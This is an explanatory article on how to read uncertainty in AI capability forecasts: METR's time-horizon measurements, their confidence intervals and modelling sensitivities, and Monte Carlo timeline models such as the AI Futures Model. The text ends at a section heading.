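# Uncertainty in AI capability forecasts: blended estimates, percentiles and extreme upper values

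## What does a distribution say about a future AI capability?

A forecast of AI capability is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or of when they will first be able to do a particular thing. People use such forecasts to judge how soon safeguards, laws or research must be ready. A forecaster can give a single number, such as a year, but forecasters increasingly publish a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over the possible outcomes. This shows both what they expect and how uncertain they are.

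Two organisations do much of this work in public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that current systems can complete. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, builds models that use measurements like METR's to estimate dates for future milestones. Both publish ranges as well as central estimates, and reading those ranges requires knowing a few statistical terms.

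### Reading a distribution

A distribution can be drawn as a curve above a horizontal line of possible outcomes. The height of the curve is the probability density, which is not itself a probability. The probability that the outcome falls between two values is the area under the curve between them, and the total area is one. The cumulative probability at a value is the area to its left, which is the chance that the outcome is at or below that value. A percentile (or quantile) reverses this calculation by starting with a probability and finding the value. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value with 90% of the probability below it. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile holds 80% of the probability, so a forecaster who honestly gives such a range should expect one outcome in five to fall outside it.

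People who want a single number usually use the median (the 50th percentile), the mode (the value where the density peaks) or the mean (the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability). The three are equal on a symmetric bell curve but differ on a lopsided one, because a few very large values pull the mean up without moving the median.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) illustrates how far a mean can exceed a median, though its data describe researchers' habits and not a forecast. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, while usage at the 90th percentile was $23,000. Those two figures are enough to show that the mean was well above the median. Even if the lower half of the researchers used nothing and everyone else used the least that the figures allow, the mean would be about $3,260.

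A range may be a confidence interval or a credible interval, and the two look the same in print. A 95% confidence interval is computed from data by a procedure that would cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples. That is not the probability that the true value lies inside the particular range reported, though people often read it that way. A 95% credible interval does contain 95% of a forecaster's or a model's probability, but it requires someone to supply a starting opinion for the data to revise.

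METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives both a confidence interval and a range that resembles a credible interval. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall judgement was that the pace had roughly doubled, but that the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. This wider range presumably allows for doubts that the calculation leaves out, such as that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Like a credible interval, the range is based on judgement, but the press account gives no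 percentage for it, so nobody could later score it.

### Horizons, doublings and effective compute

Much of this forecasting starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts an AI system will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

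METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings of the term "time horizon". The hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI can work by itself. AI agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person would. The person is also assumed to be new to the project, without a regular employee's background knowledge. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour 50% horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

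Equal multiples of the horizon also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

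The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. A difference of a few months in it greatly changes the growth over a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) converts METR's older estimate of seven months into growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and puts the newer pace at a factor of about 10. A doubling time of four months, which falls between the two, gives a factor of eight.

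Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A company that learns to train an equally good model with half the computation has doubled its effective compute with the same chips. The AI Futures Project uses effective compute to link today's measurements to its milestones. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the original version of their model used time horizons to set how much effective compute this milestone requires. They acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

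### Today's level, a future level, or a date

A distribution can describe a capability that exists today, in which case better testing can in principle reduce the uncertainty. The answer still depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in its own research work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That would put the task length at which they succeed half the time at a few hours at most. Ramez Naam emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) and argues that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research, which is messier. OpenAI's task lengths are themselves estimates, and its mix of work is very different from METR's. The two results measure different things,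 so they don't contradict each other, and a forecast has to specify which one it extends.

Other forecasts concern the level that a capability will reach by a fixed date. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) discusses predictions of this sort that its author made for the year on January 14, 2026. By the following month, the author thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, even the most aggressive model-based distribution gave a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. After METR's Anthropic report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it a speed-up of 1.7. If they read the report correctly, the outcome was in the top 4% of the distribution, but METR itself was unsure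 how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The most familiar forecasts are about when a milestone will arrive. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast was conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much, and a distribution for dates means little without its conditions.

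The upper tail, or high end, of a forecast represents very high capability if the forecast is of a level, but very late arrival, or no arrival at all, if it is of a date. A forecaster who gives "never" a 15% probability has no 90th percentile to report, because only 85% of the probability falls on actual dates. The forecast can still have a median date, but it has no finite mean.

### A 16-hour horizon, two years on

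Suppose the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and that the horizon will keep doubling at a constant but unknown pace. In this invented example, a forecaster's median for the doubling time is 4 months, with a 10th percentile of 2.67 months and a 90th percentile of 6 months. That median is similar to real estimates. In the April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues lowered their median from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

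The distribution of the doubling time is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In practice this makes the uncertainty symmetric in ratios. Six months is 4 multiplied by 1.5, and 2.67 months is 4 divided by 1.5. After *t* months, with a doubling time of *D* months, the horizon in hours is

16 × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Setting *t* to 24 gives the levels after two years. Reaching 1,024 hours takes six doublings, so the waiting time is 6 × *D*.

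| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Horizon after 24 months | Time to reach 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67 months (10th percentile) | 9 | 8,192 hours (90th percentile) | 16 months (10th percentile) |
| 4 months (median) | 6 | 1,024 hours (median) | 24 months (median) |
| 6 months (90th percentile) | 4 | 256 hours (10th percentile) | 36 months (90th percentile) |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the median is about half a year of one person's work. The 10th percentile is a little over six weeks and the 90th is about four years.

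The forecaster began with symmetric uncertainty but ended with a range that extends 768 hours below the median and 7,168 above it. Part of the asymmetry comes from dividing 24 months by the doubling time, which gives 4, 6 or 9 doublings, so the fast case has three more than the median while the slow case has only two fewer. The rest comes from compounding, since two fewer doublings divide the horizon by four and three more multiply it by eight. Evenly spaced counts of 4, 6 and 8 doublings would still have produced a lopsided range of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 hours.

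The 99th percentile of the horizon is about 94,000 hours, or 47 years of work, and the formula sets no upper limit. The mean is infinite because, as the doubling time shrinks towards zero, the horizon grows faster than the probability falls. A computer simulation of the example would give a finite average, but its size would depend on which extreme values happened to be drawn.

The same beliefs look less extreme when expressed as dates. The range is 16 to 36 months and only mildly skewed, with a mode of about 22 months, a median of 24 and a mean of about 25. Switching to dates loses no information. The chance that the horizon is at least 1,024 hours at month 24 is the same as the chance that it reached 1,024 hours by month 24, which is 50%. A forecaster whose 90th percentile for the level looks ridiculous may have an ordinary-looking 10th percentile for the date.

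The example also understates the uncertainty by treating the starting point as known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation he tried. An error that large in the starting horizon would multiply or divide every level in the table by 2.3. This equals about 1.2 doublings, so the median date would move by roughly five months. Over two years, uncertainty about the doubling time matters more, because it compounds.

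### Planning on one number

Reducing a distribution to one answer can make forecasters seem further apart than they are. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees with the AI Futures Project's view that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. He puts the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". The two views are opposites as yes-or-no predictions, but their probabilities may be quite close, and both give the other outcome a substantial chance. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than the fast case allows or has no fallback for the slow one.

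In the invented example, the median alone doesn't show the risk that a capability will arrive too early or too late for someone's plans. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to bring a rule into force and wants it in place before AI reaches a 1,024-hour horizon. The median of 24 months is six months after the rule would take effect, but the distribution gives an 18% chance that AI reaches that horizon before then. For a research group that needs such a system to study and has funding for 30 months, there is a 24% chance that the money runs out before the system exists.

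## Why do measurements of today's AI systems have such high upper bounds?

The invented example treated a 16-hour horizon as known, but real measurements near that level are very imprecise. In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is a little under half the estimate, while the upper bound is five and a half times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task in METR's suite.

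This interval is too wide to show whether even a simple prediction has come true. In January, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. All three numbers fall inside the interval for Opus 4.6, which was already out by early March. Opus 4.6 may have reached 24 hours ten months earlier than she expected, or its horizon may have been less than a quarter of that.

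### From human times to a curve

METR's suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR needs a human completion time for each task, so it recruits professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen report that 29% of the tasks rely on such expert estimates.

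The rest of the calculation appears in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026. An AI system attempts each task, typically eight times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, separately for each AI:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the predicted chance of success on a task that a human completes in time *t*. The fit uses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task in a large family gets less weight, so that one kind of task doesn't dominate.

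When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). METR estimates that Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. This slope is shallow enough that the curve still predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite.

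Since two numbers fix the whole curve, the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that an AI that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

### Resampling the tasks

METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which uses the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the similar tasks METR might have written. It draws task families at random, with replacement, so some families come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family in the same way, and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons forms the confidence interval.

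Redrawing families and tasks as well as attempts matters because an AI's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. With a curve like METR's, independent attempts would all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases, but Fithian and Nguyen found that this happened in 83%. Eight attempts at one task are therefore much less informative than one attempt at each of eight tasks, and running the AI more times on the same tasks does little to narrow the interval.

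An AI in the middle of the suite's range passes many shorter tasks and fails many longer ones, so the data constrain both ends of its fitted curve. Opus 4.6 has few failures above its horizon, so the upper end of its curve is poorly constrained. When a bootstrap sample happens to leave out some of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the refitted curve declines very slowly and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. With no failures at all, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. A sample with extra failures lowers the horizon by less, because it still includes successes on many shorter tasks.

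METR's published intervals show this effect. The first five rows below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update that introduced the current suite. The last row uses Cotra's figures.

| AI system | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower bound | Upper bound ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
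| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The lower bound stays within a factor of about two of the estimate throughout. The upper bound starts to move further from the estimate once the horizon reaches a few hours, and the gap is much larger for Opus 4.6 than for any earlier model.

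The shallow slope adds to the problem, because it means a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. If Opus 4.6 really succeeds on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would be about 24 hours, with *β* fixed at 0.6. At 70%, it would be about 50 hours. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so different results on three of them would change the success rate on long tasks by about ten percentage points.

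Adding long tasks lowers the upper bound. The January update enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose slightly, from 289 to 320 minutes, but its upper bound dropped from about 21 hours to about 12. The old upper bound mostly reflected a shortage of long tasks, and it was not evidence that Opus 4.5 might have a 21-hour horizon.

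The new tasks also changed the results for other models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from roughly 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite to 3 hours 34 minutes, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The bootstrap doesn't account for such a shift because it only redraws tasks that METR already has.

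### How much the analysis matters

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise, but this one made every curve too shallow. Most of the tasks used to test a strong AI are shorter than its horizon, so flattening its curve moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

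The newsletter Natural20 reported the first estimate for Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, with an upper bound of 98 hours. Two days after the fix, Cotra gave an estimate of 12 hours, with an upper bound of 66 hours. If the newsletter copied METR's figures correctly, the estimate fell by about a sixth and the upper bound by a third. The upper bound depends most on the part of the curve beyond the data, where an error in the slope has the largest effect.

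The choice of curve also matters. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A steep curve fits even a few such failures badly, so the fitted curve comes out flatter. In its March analysis, METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's record to a perfect score on every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

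METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks. The reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 and a factor of 2 in its 80% horizon. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the headline number.

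Leaving out the 34 public tasks has an even larger effect, lowering the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, although most other models change by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them, including one on which Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and Opus 4.5 never did.

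Training on the public tasks could have produced such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that a handful of tasks can simply matter this much. That seems plausible given how sensitive the fitted curve is, and it means that almost five hours of a 12-hour horizon depend on a few test items.

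Errors in the human times are harder to assess. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest will tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, so the horizon estimates for the strongest AI systems are probably too high as well.

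One simple check caps all task lengths at eight hours, so a 20-hour task counts as an eight-hour one. This lowers recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. METR also used SIMEX, which adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. SIMEX puts Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that number and can't rule out any true reduction between zero and 60%.

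Applying SIMEX to the private tasks alone gives 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower bound of the interval Cotra reported. METR says reasonable choices of method generally keep the estimate inside its confidence interval. But the interval doesn't account for those choices, because every bootstrap draw uses the same method and the same human times. A range that covered both kinds of uncertainty would have to be wider. For example, two independent lognormal errors that each amount to a factor of 2 combine to a factor of about 2.7.

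Most of METR's alternative choices also give lower horizons, which is a reason to take the top of the interval less seriously than the bottom. But some would raise the horizons by lengthening the measured human times. METR's Kwa notes that using the ordinary average would lengthen these times by about 25%. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also lengthen them.

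### What outside reanalyses add

Fithian and Nguyen's recalculated horizons come from two models. Both let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. One also uses item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. When tested on task families left out of the fit, both models did better on all 12 measures than a version of METR's curve that has one slope for all AI systems.

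The improvement came mainly from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, however, the three fitted curves nearly coincide, so a better curve doesn't solve the problem of high upper bounds, which comes from having too few hard tasks. According to the paper, there is also no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in the same way beyond the present range. An upper bound of 66 hours depends on a part of the curve that no task in the suite has tested.

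The data are just as weak a guide to the shape of future growth. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used an item-response model to fit four growth curves to METR's results: a steady exponential, two that allowed growth to accelerate, and one that levelled off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

The steady exponential gives a 95% credible interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date at which the 50% horizon reaches 125 years of human work, and one of the accelerating curves gives July 2028 to March 2032. The average dates are more than two and a half years apart, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches 125 years. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The data didn't change the starting assumption about that date at all, so a forecast made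 with such a curve only reproduces the assumed date.

Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because it ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Kwa replied that METR's curve does reflect this variation, since METR fits it to both easy and hard tasks. Moss then withdrew the description of METR's method, but not the lower estimate. A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's figures for recent systems. He guessed that Moss's model had treated errors in the researchers' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. Two careful models thus disagree about whether METR's figures are too high or too low, so an 80% horizon is considerably more uncertain than its published interval suggests.

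Estimates of the past growth rate agree much more closely than estimates of the horizons themselves. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. METR estimates 131 days since 2023, which is also about 4.3 months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Growth rates are steadier because many errors affect all the AI systems alike. If every human time were 30% too long, every horizon would also be 30% too long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, doubling times also varied much less than horizons.

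However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An error that affects only long tasks would distort the trend, because it would raise or lower the estimates for the newest systems but not the older ones. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Doubts that no bootstrap covers

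The bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts but not people, so the printed intervals are calculated with the human times held fixed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that these times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. Kwa partly agrees, saying that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed. Timing faster people would give a shorter human time for every task and lower every horizon.

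The software that runs the AI can also affect the measurement. When METR moved to a new testing system, it ran five models on the same older tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old system to 164 on the new one, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of the difference is chance, and METR considers the overall effect small, but two of the five models scored significantly higher on the old system.

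The gap between the suite and other kinds of work is much larger. Kwa reports that horizons on visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Witkin emphasises how artificial METR's tasks are, since all of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with or against other AI agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR had listed these differences itself.

Even within one company, AI success rates can vary widely with the kind of work. In OpenAI's records of its own research, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A manager can't use a confidence interval from METR's suite to predict which of these rates to expect, because the interval describes, at best, how the AI would do on more tasks of the kind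 that METR writes.

### The November 2026 update

METR added new AI systems to its original chart one at a time, ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026. On 20 November it published a broader assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The assessment includes diagnostics for time horizons and uses a capability index called the MCI, which has its own modelling method.

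An index of ability can avoid some of the problems with measuring in hours. Fithian and Nguyen found that their model's ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, so a chart of abilities would show nearly the same progress without any claim about task length. But readers can't picture what a given score means, and time horizons became popular because an hour of work is easy to understand.

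Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and that METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. The longer tasks should lower the upper bounds for strong models, as the January additions did for Opus 4.5, but only to the extent that the estimated human times are accurate. Measuring horizons reliably at very high success rates would require many more tasks. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

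METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models do badly on open-ended work.

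Tasks like these are hard to score because people have to decide whether an answer is good enough, and the standard they choose affects the result. The data put no upper limit on an AI's horizon for a kind of work if the AI passes every task, and no lower limit if it fails every task, as with the test designs. After a complete failure, METR would need easier versions of the task to find out how far the AI is from succeeding.

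## How does a forecasting model produce a range of outcomes?

Forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive takes a measured time horizon and estimates of how fast the horizon will grow, how long it must become, and how much AI will speed up its own development. These estimates are all uncertain, so a forecaster can use Monte Carlo simulation, running a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from stated distributions and then reading percentiles off the results.

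The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed models of this kind. The December 2025 version has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in "research taste" (skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them). In the third, AI improves itself, and the outcomes of different runs range from superintelligence within months to a stall that lasts until the company gets more computing power.

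The first stage expresses METR's trend in effective compute instead of dates and extends it to the time horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. This gives the effective compute required, though later versions also use other methods to set it. The model then projects when a leading company will have that much, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI.

### A simulation with five runs

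A stripped-down version of the first stage needs only three uncertain inputs. Suppose that the best AI has a time horizon of one hour today. *D* is the number of months the next doubling will take, *n* is the number of doublings needed to reach the Automated Coder, and *k* is how long each doubling takes relative to the one before. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential. If *k* is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. The total time in months is

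*D* × (1 − *k*^*n*) / (1 − *k*)

or simply *n* × *D* when *k* is 1.

The forecaster chooses a distribution for each input, draws one value from each, and calculates the arrival time. These are five invented draws, sorted by result:

| *D* (months) | *k* | Horizon needed | *n* | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 1,024 hours (half a working year) | 10 | 26 months |
| 4 | 0.92 | 262,144 hours (131 working years) | 18 | 39 months |
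| 6 | 0.9 | 262,144 hours | 18 | 51 months |
| 5 | 1 | 16,384 hours (8 working years) | 14 | 70 months |
| 6 | 1 | 262,144 hours | 18 | 108 months |

The median is the middle result, 51 months. With 10,000 runs, the 10th percentile would be roughly the 1,000th earliest arrival and the 90th percentile the 9,000th.

Percentiles from a small number of runs are unreliable, especially in the tails. If a forecaster has only 40 runs, the 90th percentile depends on the four or five highest results. With 10,000 runs, random error typically shifts the share of outcomes below the reported 90th percentile by only about 0.3 percentage points. Extra runs reduce only this random error, and can't correct a badly chosen input or add factors the model leaves out.

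### Which inputs come from data

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it has data for only some of its inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". These are some of the most important:

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the horizon | METR's measurements, plus judgement about whether the recent faster pace will last |
| Change in difficulty from one doubling to the next (*k*) | Mostly judgement |
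| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| Growth in computing power and staff | Past growth, plus judgement about when it will slow |
| Speed-up of research from partial automation | Weak evidence: researchers report large gains, but a METR study found that people overestimate them |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves | How fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures |

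Guesses about the horizon requirement can vary widely. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, used an estimate of about 125 years of human work. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether one month might be enough or 100 years would be needed.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Thomas Kwa, leaves out time horizons. Kwa counts 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model and uses eight in his own. He starts by assuming that software efficiency is improving fivefold a year and that AI can already automate 25% to 50% of AI research. His median date for 99% automation is 2032. A model with eight inputs is much easier to check, but Kwa describes his input ranges as "basically educated guesses", so it still relies heavily on judgement.

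### What shapes the tails

Two forecasters who agree on the range of an input can still get different tails if they assume different distributions. The original *AI 2027* model used lognormal distributions. Its 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, and a lognormal distribution with that range has a 1% chance of exceeding about 15 months. METR used triangular distributions, which rise to a peak and fall to zero at fixed endpoints. A triangular distribution from 2.5 to 9 months would never produce a value above 9.

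The choice of distribution also affects probabilities within the range. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, which measures how strongly extra research effort improves AI software. When *r* is above 1, AI that does its own research can keep accelerating without more chips. Forethought used a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios and implies a 58% chance that *r* is above 1. A uniform distribution over the same range would have given an 81% chance.

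Correlation between inputs also widens the tails. If two stages of development each have a standard deviation of two years, their total has a standard deviation of 2.8 years when the stages are independent and 4 years when they are perfectly correlated. The AI Futures Project links the inputs for coding and research taste, so runs with fast progress in one tend to have fast progress in the other. The self-improvement that comes from research taste alone is at least as aggressive as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right, because a late start would leave companies with far more computing power for the final stage.

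METR drew its inputs independently, which makes very late dates less likely. Kwa found that his median moves past 2036 only if automation is slow to improve and new software gains also become much harder to find. If each of these had a 10% chance, both would occur in only 1% of runs with independent draws, but in up to 10% if they had a common cause, such as AI research being harder than it looks.

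Feedback from automation affects the tails differently. In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating a fraction *f* of the work multiplies effective labour by 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. Research output grows much less, because extra labour has diminishing returns and experiments still need chips. Kwa's ranges imply that output scales with labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35. With a power of 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 2.5.

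Runs that are already ahead get help from AI first, which stretches the upper tail of a forecast of capability levels. In a forecast of dates, this makes the early percentiles earlier. The size of the effect depends on how the model treats diminishing returns. The *AI 2027* model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. The AI Futures Project later took into account that new gains get harder to find, and lowered its estimates of how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. Together these changes moved the forecast date for that milestone about two years later.

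### Why the late tail is so long

Computing power and staff at AI companies have been growing very fast, and most forecasters expect this growth to slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, money and recruitment. The slowdown barely affects a run of the model that reaches the milestone before it begins, but a run that is slightly short of the milestone at that point can take many more years to reach it.

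For METR's inputs, Kwa assumes that computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, and that the yearly factor then falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. A tenfold increase would take 2.4 years at a factor of 2.6, 3.3 years at 2 and more than 10 years at 1.25. The human workforce is assumed to double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than seven years.

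In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. Slowing growth also means that new evidence can widen a forecast. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates might increase the uncertainty by spreading the probability over more years of slow growth.

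The date of 2062 is much less certain than the existence of a long tail, because the late percentiles depend on extrapolating the time-horizon trend far into the future. The AI Futures Project wrote that it "wouldn't dream" of confidently extrapolating that trend for thirty years, although its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

### Exponential or faster

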